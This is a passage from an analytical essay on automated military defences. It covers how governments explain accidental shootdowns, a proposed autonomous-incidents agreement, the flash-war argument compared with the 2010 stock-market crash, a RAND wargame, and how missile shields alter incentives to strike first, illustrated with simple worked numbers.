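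How far an explanation should change the victim's mind depends on how likely a deliberate attacker would be to offer it. Take a government that initially puts the chance of an accident at 30%. The other percentages here are invented too:

| What the shooter's government does | How likely after an accident | How likely after a deliberate attack | Victim's new estimate that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
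| Says it was an accident | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Hands over the weapon's full records | 50% | 5% | 81% |

A statement that the shootdown was an accident barely changes a rival's estimate of whether it was deliberate, because a liar could easily say the same thing. The weapon's records are much more persuasive because a deliberate attacker would have to forge them convincingly. But they would also show the rival how the weapon classifies targets and how to fool it. The US Navy removed the Aegis settings from its published investigation of the Vincennes shootdown, which was reasonable for military secrecy but left Iran unable to check part of the American account.

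Blaming the machine can also be awkward for the government that owns it. If the fault is in the software, every battery of that type may have it, and the victim can reasonably demand that all of them be switched to manual control. In a crisis, that could leave cities or bases exposed to missiles. Families and governments also often want someone to be punished, as Aliyev did, and there may be nobody to punish for a software fault. A government may find it easier to blame an operator, whom it can put on trial. In 2023, an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces over the shootdown of Flight 752.

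### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to make accidents easier to explain, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in 1972 after years of collisions and near-collisions between their ships and aircraft. It required ships to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and set up regular meetings between the two navies to discuss complaints. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts it among the measures the two countries used to avoid miscalculation (CNAS 2021). Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

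The old rules do not fully cover uncrewed systems. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on a US drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, destroying it. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), the fighter's manoeuvres would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

The new agreement would encourage countries to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, and to notify each other in ways that keep an accident from escalating. Thomas Shugart's *Uncrewed but Confident*, summarised by CNAS (2024), suggests further measures, including agreeing in advance on possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems and creating a way to signal that one of these systems is out of control.

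| Problem after a wrong shot | What an agreement could provide | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side knows whom to call | A permanent contact and a standard form of report | The shooter may need days to find out what happened |
| The victim suspects an attack | Advance notice of where automatic weapons operate | The victim can't observe which mode a weapon was in |
| The weapon may fire again | A signal for loss of control, and zones that armed uncrewed systems avoid | Switching a defence off may expose what it protects |
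| The public wants retaliation | An official process that gives leaders a reason to wait | Anger over deaths, and fear of looking weak |

Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. During a crisis, a government has more reason to hide where its automatic defences are and to doubt what the other side reports. He also warns that countries may be reluctant to disclose anything that reveals their capabilities or helps a competitor improve its systems. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is nevertheless right for an agreement, because the technology is now mature enough for military use but states can still influence how they will use it.

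The airliner cases suggest that an agreement would help only with some accidents. Putin and Aliyev spoke within three days of the crash near Aktau, so they had a channel, but Putin wasn't willing to use it to admit what had happened. An agreement might have made withholding that admission more embarrassing without forcing him to make it.

In 1988 the United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations, and a direct line between their forces might well have helped. But the first messages sent over it would have repeated the crew's mistakes. The Pentagon initially said the airliner was diving outside its normal route, which Iran's air traffic controllers had good reason to know was false. The claim would have looked to Tehran like a lie to cover up a deliberate attack. The safest first message after a mistaken shot is therefore short: our weapon fired, we did not order an attack, we have stopped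 it from firing again, and we will send the records when we have checked them.

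## Whether automated defences make conflict faster

Automated defences could speed up war in two ways. Over years, better defences could lead attackers to send larger and faster salvos, and defenders could automate more of their work to keep up. Rival automated systems could also start a "flash war" by reacting to each other within seconds or minutes, before anyone can stop them. There is good evidence for the slower process. Nobody has observed a flash war, and a defence that only shoots down missiles in flight would add very little to one.

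### Larger salvos and more automation

In Ukraine the slow process has taken only a few years. Russia began attacking with Shahed drones in September 2022, and Ukraine formed mobile teams with machine guns, a cheap defence against a slow, low-flying target. In November 2024 the Ukrainian air force counted a record 188 drones in one night. Ten months later the record was 810. Russia also began flying the drones above machine-gun range, and Ukraine turned to interceptor drones. Russia has since used more of a jet-powered version that reportedly flies at over 300 km/h, close to the top speed of many interceptors.

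Concentrating an attack into a shorter time puts as much pressure on the defender as enlarging it. Suppose each interception occupies a pilot for 15 minutes. If 810 drones arrive evenly over six hours, each pilot can deal with 24, so about 34 pilots are enough. If the same 810 arrive within one hour, each pilot can deal with only four, and the defender needs about 203 pilots or software that does part of their work.

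But better defences are only one cause of this sequence. Russia launched more drones partly because its factories were making more, and Russian jamming gives Ukraine a reason to automate the last part of an interception whatever the size of the raid.

The history of anti-ship missiles is harder to interpret. A few years after Phalanx entered service in 1980, the Soviet navy received the Moskit, a missile that flies at more than twice the speed of sound and gives a ship about a third of the warning time that a subsonic missile does. But Soviet designers had started work on it in the 1970s, so it can't simply have been a response to Phalanx.

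Attackers plan around automatic defences. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, report that saturation attacks are a key future capability for beating defences, and that research on drone swarms focuses particularly on defeating automatic defences. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, writes that hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, may also evade defences built for other kinds of missile, and that armed forces could use them early in a war against air-defence radars and missile batteries. Defenders respond in turn, with Japan, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States developing integrated air and missile defences as China's missile advantage grows, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Missiles and multipolarity* (2026).

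Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this could become an arms race in speed, in which armed forces automate decisions they would rather leave to people because a rival has done so. In remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor delegated more.

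The pressure to react faster affects defences differently from weapons that fight each other directly. Two drones in a dogfight each need to react faster than the other, so both sides always have a reason to make theirs faster. A ship's gun only has to be fast enough to stop the incoming missile, and it gains nothing from being faster than the guns on a rival's ships. A navy can therefore leave its defences as they are until the missiles change, which happens over years and gives people time to notice. The pressure still leaves operators less time for each engagement and leads them to keep automatic modes on for longer, which raises the accident risk without necessarily spreading the war.

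### The flash-war argument

Altmann and Sauer imagine two rival drone swarms close together during a severe political crisis. Each side's software has to react to signs of attack in a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits might be destroyed before it can fire. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden movement or a malfunction could cause one swarm to fire, and the other would fire back. Nobody can predict how the exchange would go, because the two programs have never interacted and neither side would lend the other its software for a test.

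They contrast this with the false alarms of the Cold War, when sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both looked like nuclear attacks. People checked and held back. They had time to do so because the missiles or bombers would have taken at least ten minutes, and sometimes hours, to arrive.

Horowitz analyses the problem in terms of deterrence. His 2019 article *When Speed Kills* concentrates on two features of autonomous weapons, their speed and the reduced human control over them. The University of Oxford's summary of his talk on the article, also titled *When Speed Kills*, covers both arms races and the danger that a crisis or war escalates. *Risky Business*, from the US nuclear-risk group NTI, reports his view that a country fighting at machine speed may win faster but may also lose faster. A government that fears a very quick defeat has a reason to give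 its machines authority in advance.

Scharre worries more about how such a fight would end. He compares the people in charge to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but cannot intervene in each move. CNAS reports that Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people could lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end the war.

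Altmann and Sauer's argument is mostly about future swarms. They call ship guns and missile batteries "automatic" forerunners of autonomous weapons, because these weapons repeat programmed actions within tight limits. They make an important exception for systems that automatically fire at the source of incoming fire, which make it harder to distinguish defence from offence.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

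Writers who warn of flash wars usually point to the US stock market. According to the two US regulators that investigated the 2010 crash, a large investment fund started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

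In one period of 14 seconds, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, at its lowest point, then regained most of the loss within half an hour.

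Regulators then added more circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically when prices move too far. From June 2010, a 10% move in a large company's shares within five minutes led to a five-minute pause. Price limits for individual shares later replaced that rule. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Pauses can also cause problems, as on 24 August 2015, when more than 1,200 of them made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

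| | Stock market | Rival weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop both sides | The exchange or regulator | Nobody |
| What people can undo | Exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades from 2010 | A destroyed aircraft stays destroyed |
| Rules | Shared and public | Separate and secret |
| Time for one reaction | Often less than a thousandth of a second | From under a second to many minutes |

The first three rows suggest that a runaway exchange of fire would be harder to stop than a market crash, and more harmful. The last row suggests that it would usually be slower than a crash. Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, rightly stresses that no authority can halt both sides in a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading. But either government can still build limits into its own weapons, and that may be enough.

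### When a defence can take part

Altmann and Sauer give a simpler example of programs driving each other to extremes. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules from the daily prices. One program set its price at about 0.998 times its rival's, and the rival set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Together, these rules raised the price by about 27% each round, so a $100 book would pass $23 million after about 52 rounds.

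Shots can multiply in a similar way. Suppose each automated shot draws on average g automated shots in reply. One shot leads to g replies, those lead to g² more, and the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. From 1 upwards the total has no limit until the weapons run out or someone stops them. The values of g in this table are invented, and only their order matters:

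| What the defence fires at | What might reply automatically | g | Total shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in flight | Almost nothing | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Drones with armed escorts | The escorts | 0.5 | 2 |
| Crewed aircraft | Launchers programmed to protect them | 0.9 | 10 |
| Launchers on the other side's territory | Other launchers | 1 or more | No limit |

A Phalanx that destroys a missile is in the top row. The missile cannot shoot back, and its owner expected to lose it anyway.

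Missile defences could repeatedly trigger each other only if they mistook interceptors for attacking missiles. Suppose two rival batteries each cover the other's airspace, and one fires an interceptor at a false track. The other battery's radar detects the interceptor crossing the border. If each battery has a probability p of classifying an interceptor as a threat, and fires two interceptors at each threat, then each interceptor triggers an average of g = 2p more. When p is 1%, the exchange ends almost immediately. It would keep growing only if p were above 50%, which is unlikely because the computer predicts where each object will land, and an interceptor is seldom heading for anything the battery protects. However, a software flaw that gives the same wrong answer every time could push p close to 100% for every interceptor in the exchange.

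Automatic counter-fire is much more dangerous. The radars of some base and vehicle defences can already calculate where a shot came from, and people then decide how to respond. If an army let software fire two missiles at each launcher it located, and three quarters of those missiles drew the same response from the other side, g would be 1.5. The missiles might be ordinary ground-attack weapons, but a defensive sensor would have triggered the exchange.

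An exchange can fade even if one side fires back more shots than it receives. If side A fires three shots for every one it receives and side B fires one for every ten, each full round multiplies the number of shots by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Either government can therefore prevent a fully automatic runaway exchange by requiring a person's approval for counter-fire, even if its rival does not. Altmann and Sauer also accept that their mechanism would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons.

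### RAND's wargame

RAND, a US research organisation that works for the armed forces, tested some of these ideas with human players in a wargame. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND's 2020 report on the game, calls itself exploratory. The scenario was a future confrontation in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies, chiefly Japan, in which both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. An account by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives the moves:

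1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. A US cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. Following its AI's directions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The US players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
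4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the US and Japanese fleets. Despite their missile defences, the ships suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory.

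The game stopped there, but the US side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves only weakly supports this. The US players failed to understand a blockade that an AI had suggested, and China's players found it easy to attack uncrewed machines. The decisive step was the sinking of a crewed submarine, which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes as a deliberate response to behaviour that Japan and the United States had decided was unacceptable. None of the moves in the foundation's account looks like automated systems repeatedly firing back at each other.

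RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. According to the Sasakawa account, RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. The United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the first arrangement left the US side reacting to China's moves.

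Players in the game set their ship defences to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, much as a driver might take his hands off the wheel to frighten an opponent. The signal provoked no reaction in the game, but in a real crisis it would still leave more weapons in automatic mode when mistakes are most dangerous.

The result of a single wargame depends heavily on who plays it, and neither country had large forces of this kind when RAND ran this one, so the behaviour of the machines was partly guesswork. Studies in which language models play governments, such as the one in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), test the advice a model gives rather than how a defensive weapon behaves.

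### What would slow a real exchange down

The most obvious difference from a stock market is that missiles take time to arrive. Suppose two rivals have launchers 200 km apart, their missiles average 1,000 m/s, they have 64 missiles between them, and g is 1.5. Each missile takes 200 seconds to arrive. If each side replies only after an impact, they will have fired about eight missiles after ten minutes, and people will have had several chances to stop the exchange.

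But if the software fires back five seconds after it detects a launch, the launchers will be empty after about 40 seconds, when the first missile has covered a fifth of the distance. Travel time helps only if the weapons wait before firing back. It also helps little at very short range, or against lasers and cyberattacks, which arrive almost at once. The objection is strong for defences against long-range missiles, because most of these defences have no reason to fire at anything except the missile.

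Commanders also have reasons to stay in control. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior US officers want people in the loop because they know that machines make mistakes and that no test can show how a weapon will react to a real enemy. US commanders acted on similar worries in 2003, when they withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own. This was a kind of circuit breaker, but it took days and came only after a second accidental shootdown. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities and that awareness of the risks may make them more careful with AI. He also expects "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when users trust it more than they should. During such a period, a rival's apparent success could overcome commanders' peacetime caution.

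The decision to widen a war would still be political. Even if 64 missiles flew in 40 seconds, the shooting would stop when the launchers were empty, and leaders would then have to decide whether to move more forces or attack new targets. They would be dealing with deaths and with doubts about whether the other side had meant to attack. Another RAND report, written for the US Air Force, found that individual technologies typically contribute to deterrence failing without being the main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several of them aggravate the usual causes at once. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also warns that there is a great deal of hype about how far military AI will transform deterrence.

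A flash war is therefore better understood as a possible opening clash than as a whole war. Such a clash could begin a crisis by destroying ships and killing crews before any leader had heard about it.

### Self-defence as a route into war

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could influence the decision to go to war. It could advise leaders, or automated self-defence could in effect start the fighting by itself. Their examples of automated self-defence are autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that react to each other, and automatic responses to cyberattacks. They cite the legal scholar Ashley Deeks and her colleagues, who also discuss the possibility of automated self-defence starting a conflict.

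Governments have long let ship captains fire in self-defence without asking the capital, and the captain of the Vincennes used that authority in 1988. Automated defences change who or what interprets the instruction. Scharre gives the example of an officer who is told that he may use force to defend himself but must not start a war. A person can work out roughly what this means in an unexpected situation, but for software, someone must translate it beforehand into rules about tracks, distances and targets.

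Writing the firing rule for a close-in gun is fairly easy. If the missile is real, the ship is already under attack, and destroying the missile harms nobody on the other side. A rule that lets a battery fire at a launcher in another country is very different, because the engineers who write it are deciding in advance when their state will attack foreign territory. Under the UN Charter, a state may normally use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and a false track would provide neither justification.

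A government could therefore leave the automatic mode unrestricted against missiles in flight and require a person's approval for shots at launchers and crewed aircraft. It could also make the system stop after a set number of shots at aircraft until someone checks the results. Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would agree to limit how autonomous swarms interact, because the limits would reduce their military capability too much. Requiring approval for counter-fire would reduce a defender's capability much less, since its ships and bases could still shoot down everything already flying towards them.

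## How automated defences change the incentives to attack

When a country arms itself, it usually frightens its neighbours, who see weapons that might one day hit them and buy more of their own. This problem is known as the security dilemma. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that two conditions ease it. The first is that defence has the advantage, meaning that territory is easier to hold than to take. The second is that neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where both are true, countries that only want to keep what they have can all be safe.

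If automated defences met both conditions, that would be a strong reason to welcome many more of them despite the accidents. They meet each condition only in part, and how far they do so depends largely on what they protect.

### Can a neighbour tell that a weapon is defensive?

The clearest case of a purely defensive weapon is a fort, because it cannot move into another country. A gun turret bolted down beside a power station comes close. Trophy doesn't, because the tank it protects can advance. Anti-aircraft missiles can also support an attack, even though they only hit aircraft that come within range. In 1973 Egypt relied on them to cover the army it sent across the Suez Canal against Israel. Kallenborn writes in *Swords and Shields* that most autonomous weapons now in use provide tactical defence, but that tactical defence can also protect an invading force.

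Drones make it harder to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An interceptor drone and a small attack drone can be nearly the same machine, so a neighbouring state learns little about their purpose by counting them.

### Who gains when both sides buy more

Jervis judged whether attack or defence had the advantage by asking whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Kallenborn argues that autonomy may help the defender because defensive machines don't need to move, engineers can design them for known terrain, and the defender can alter that terrain to confuse the attacker's machines. But he also points to swarms of cheap drones meant to overwhelm air defences, and concludes that the net effect is unclear.

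Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance can shift simply because both sides spend more. Their model of an invasion has a front with ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's force to break through at a point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With equal forces, their formula gives:

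| Total force on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

As armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit thinly held points along the front. Once the armies are large enough to leave no thin points, further growth helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern when attackers and defenders both search for flaws in software.

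They doubt that it holds for missile defence. The defender would need to cover every path a missile could take, and so many interceptors in the air would get in each other's way and endanger friendly forces. Without that complete coverage, they use a standard model:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of missiles, D is the number of interceptors spread evenly among them, P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile which gets past the defence hits the target. Suppose P is 80% and every missile that gets past hits. With two interceptors for each missile, 4% get through, which means four hits from 100 missiles and 40 from 1,000. To keep the average at one hit, the defender's stock has to grow faster than the attacker's:

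| Missiles fired together | Interceptors per missile | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 |
| 125 | 3 | 375 |
| 625 | 4 | 2,500 |

Whether this gives the attacker an advantage depends on the target. One or two hits can put a warship out of action, so its crew cares about the number of missiles that get through. A country with 1,000 sites to protect may care more about the percentage that get through, which stays the same if attack and defence grow at the same rate.

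Garfinkel and Dafoe consider drones more promising for the defender. Defending drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

A partial shift towards defence may not be an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack takes a lot of weapons and any war is large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. In this model, a shift towards defence could make countries that start from a very large offensive advantage worse off before it makes them better off.

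### Costs and stocks in Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, the cost of defence depends mostly on what the defender fires. Patriot's main interceptor costs about $4 million, and Lockheed Martin built roughly 600 of them in 2025, fewer than the 810 drones that Russia launched in one night that September. Against slow drones such as the Shahed, however, the defender can spend less than the attacker. A Shahed costs perhaps $35,000, though estimates vary widely. If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and succeeds half the time, the defender spends an average of $6,000 to stop a Shahed, about a sixth of what the attacker spent.

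Nobody has a comparably cheap way to stop ballistic missiles. Iran fired about 550 at Israel during their 12-day war in June 2025. According to press reports, US forces helping Israel used 100 to 150 high-altitude THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of the US stock. At roughly $13 million each, they cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion. Lockheed Martin could build 96 a year, so it could have replaced at most 64, around half of those used, by the time the United States went to war with Iran about eight months later, in 2026. In January 2026 the company and the Pentagon agreed to raise production to 400 a year.

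An expensive interceptor can still be worth firing, since a missile that gets through may destroy a power station or kill dozens of people. The stock of interceptors is a harder limit than their price, because a country at war cannot buy interceptors that nobody has built yet. In 2025 Israel eased this problem by destroying launchers inside Iran. Iran's salvos shrank within days, so the defences had fewer missiles to stop.

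### Why a limited shield can reward striking first

The same logic is much more dangerous between nuclear powers. Suppose a country has 50 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of success, and its rival has 100 nuclear missiles. If the rival fires all of them, the interceptors stop 40 on average and 60 arrive. If the country instead attacks first and destroys 80 of the missiles on the ground, it can fire two interceptors at each of the remaining 20, and on average 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 get through.

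| | Missiles that arrive without a shield | With 50 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| The rival strikes first with 100 missiles | 100 | 60 |
| The shield's owner strikes first and 20 missiles survive | 20 | 0.8 |

The shield stops more missiles in the first row (40) than in the second (19.2). But 60 nuclear missiles would ruin a country about as thoroughly as 100, while cutting the number from 20 to fewer than one could persuade a leader that a first strike is survivable. The rival can do the same calculation, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire before it loses most of its missiles, even if neither government wants a war.

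The average makes the shield look safer than it is. Each missile has a 4% chance of getting through two interceptors, so the chance that at least one of the 20 gets through is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. That figure assumes interceptors fail independently. If the 20% failure rate came from a flaw they all shared, there would be a 20% chance that all 20 missiles got through. A cautious leader would not attack on those odds, but the rival can't be sure the leader is cautious.

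The rival has several ways to respond:

- It can build more missiles. With 200, of which 40 survive the first strike, the 50 interceptors would let through 6.4 on average, eight times as many as before.
- It can hide more of them, for example on submarines, which has the same effect if another 20 survive.
- It can prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, which leaves very little time to discover a false alarm.

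In its 2025 war with Iran, Israel followed the same order with conventional weapons, attacking first and then using its shield against a weakened retaliation. Israel gave Iran's nuclear programme as its reason, but having a shield probably made the decision easier. *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, an article from February 2026, argues from the fighting in the Middle East that leaders who feel safe behind a reliable shield may see their own attacks as less risky. It also gives the best example of the opposite risk. Ukraine's lack of missile defences made an attack more attractive to Russia, which fired more than 2,000 cruise and ballistic missiles at the country between February and May 2022.

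#### Protecting weapons instead of cities

Jervis noted that nuclear deterrence reverses the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". A defence that protects cities can threaten a rival, because it frees its owner to attack. A defence around missile silos is more reassuring, because it protects the owner's ability to retaliate and so makes a surprise attack less tempting.

Many automated defences now in service protect ships, vehicles and bases, which puts them closer to the reassuring kind. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia on trucks to damage or destroy long-range bombers at their airfields, including some of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Automatic guns at those airfields would have made Russia's nuclear forces more secure without giving it any new means of attacking the United States. They would also have protected aircraft that Russia was using to bomb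 Ukrainian cities, so a defence that is stabilising between nuclear powers can still help one of them wage a war of aggression.

### Do shields make leaders more patient?

The main argument that shields prevent escalation is that leaders who lose few people have more time to think and face less pressure to retaliate. The Strategy Bridge applies this argument to Israel, which before Iron Dome could answer rocket attacks only by escalating once ceasefires failed. *How Iron Dome missile defense buys time for Israel*, an opinion article written during the 2014 fighting in Gaza, warned that rocket deaths in Tel Aviv or Jerusalem could suddenly push Israel into a ground invasion. It noted that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had cabinet approval to call up 40,000 reservists but had so far held back.

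He sent in ground forces on 17 July, nine days after the air campaign began, when Hamas fighters had crossed into Israel through a tunnel. Iron Dome may have bought those nine days, but it could not stop an attack that came from underground. The wider record is mixed:

| Fighting in Gaza | Iron Dome in service | Major Israeli ground invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | No | Yes |
| 2012 | Yes | No |
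| 2014 | Yes | Yes, after tunnel attacks |
| 2021 | Yes | No |
| From October 2023 | Yes | Yes, after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel |

Both later invasions followed ground attacks, which fits the idea that Iron Dome made rockets alone easier to tolerate. But five cases are too few to rule out other explanations, such as different governments or pressure from allies.

Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, tested whether Iron Dome discouraged attackers. They used UN security reports from 2007 to 2017 to sort the violence between Israel and Gaza into more than 1,100 short exchanges, leaving out the three major Israeli operations. They estimated a response curve for each side, showing how much harm it tried to do in return for the harm it had suffered. Militants in Gaza responded less violently after major Israeli operations, but not after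 Israel introduced Iron Dome.

That is evidence against the hope that attackers give up once their rockets become ineffective. It is weak evidence about Israeli restraint. Israel responded to only about a third of the attacks from Gaza, but that figure includes the years before Iron Dome. Leaving out the major operations also removes the periods when missile defence would matter most to a government deciding whether to invade.

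The opposing argument is that protection lets a government fight for longer. The Middle East Institute's *No, Iron Dome doesn't save Palestinian lives* finds no evidence that Iron Dome has reduced Palestinian deaths or destruction in Gaza, and suggests that it may have increased them. Yeini (2022) reports that the 2014 war killed six civilians in Israel and about 1,462 in Gaza, which led to claims that Israel's use of force was disproportionate under international law. The death tolls show that protection was one-sided, but we can't infer from them what Israel would have done without it. Its response might have been even more destructive if hundreds of Israelis had died. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) think the law should encourage states to build such defences and treat them as a form of civil defence.

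A defence system may also earn its reputation against a weak opponent. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* describes a weekend of attacks by Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group than Hamas. Only a third of its rockets launched properly and reached the air over Israeli cities, and Israel claimed to have intercepted 97% of those. One Israeli was injured for every 294 rockets, compared with one for every 12 in 2021. On these figures, only about three of every 294 rockets would have come down in a city. Most of the others failed before Iron Dome had to intercept them, so a leader who used that weekend's results to plan a war with Iran would have been far too optimistic.

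Israel's confrontation with Iran shows both effects. In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel with more than 300 drones and missiles, and the defences stopped nearly all of them. President Joe Biden reportedly urged Netanyahu to treat this as a victory, and Israel's response was small. Fourteen months later, with much the same defences, Israel started the 12-day war. Protection made both restraint and attack less risky for Israel, so it's a poor predictor of which one a government will choose.

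### Missile defence in a nuclear crisis

Powell (2003) considers a crisis between the United States and a new nuclear state with a small arsenal. In his analysis, a national missile defence gives the United States more freedom of action and makes the other state more likely to back down, but both effects are modest unless the defence is very good. Unless it is extremely effective, the defence also tends to raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, and even the risk that a nuclear weapon gets through.

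In his account, a government can reasonably push harder in a crisis even if it knows exactly how good its shield is, and pushing harder makes an attack more likely. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack by a single missile during a crisis is 1 in 1,000 without a shield. With a shield that stops 80% of missiles, the government takes a tougher line and the chance of an attack rises to 8 in 1,000. The chance of being hit is then 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 in 1,000, which is higher than without the shield.

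More generally, a shield that stops a share e of missiles backfires in this way if it makes attacks more than 1/(1 − e) times as likely. That threshold is five times for an 80% shield and 50 times for a 98% shield, which is why a nearly perfect defence is different. A fivefold increase in the risk of attack is a lot for a cautious government to accept, so Powell's warning about weapons getting through depends heavily on how much bolder the shield makes its owner.

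Spring's *Nuclear Games* reports the opposite result from exercises in which seven players represented nuclear-armed countries. Players took hostile attitudes or threatened each other less often when defences were more widespread. Spring worked for the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank that has long campaigned for missile defence, and the paper calls for aggressive US programmes to develop and deploy nuclear weapons and missiles. Players' reactions can also depend on how the organisers describe the weapons. Even if the result is accurate, it concerns a world in which many countries have defences, while the temptation to strike first is strongest when only one side has them.

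### Second-strike confidence and Golden Dome

A country's second-strike capability is its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in this ability, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A confident government can wait for people to check a warning, while one that expects to lose its weapons in the first minutes of a war has reasons to automate its warning systems or to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines that can stay hidden for months.

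Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a historical example. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, though experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz acknowledges that it is too early to test his argument with evidence. He also gives reasons for optimism, including that leaders want to keep control over nuclear weapons and that armed forces want systems that work.

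His argument concerns AI in nuclear forces, but it also applies to Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. If the shield made China or Russia less sure that they could retaliate, they would have more reason to automate their nuclear forces or to launch on warning. In 1983, when sunlight on clouds caused a false alarm, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. An officer whose country had to launch within minutes would be under much more pressure to trust the warning system.

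Golden Dome could not stop a full attack by China or Russia on anything like current plans. By the earlier rough estimate, 288 interceptors in orbit would keep one within reach of any launch site, with no time for human approval. Stopping twenty missiles launched together from the same area would therefore take about 5,760 interceptors, and each missile the attacker added would require another 288. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, and Russia had many more. But a few missiles that had survived a first strike, fired from scattered places at different times, would be much easier to stop. Golden Dome could therefore create the problem in the 50-interceptor example if it grew large enough, and the Chinese and Russian governments have to plan decades ahead without knowing how large it will be.

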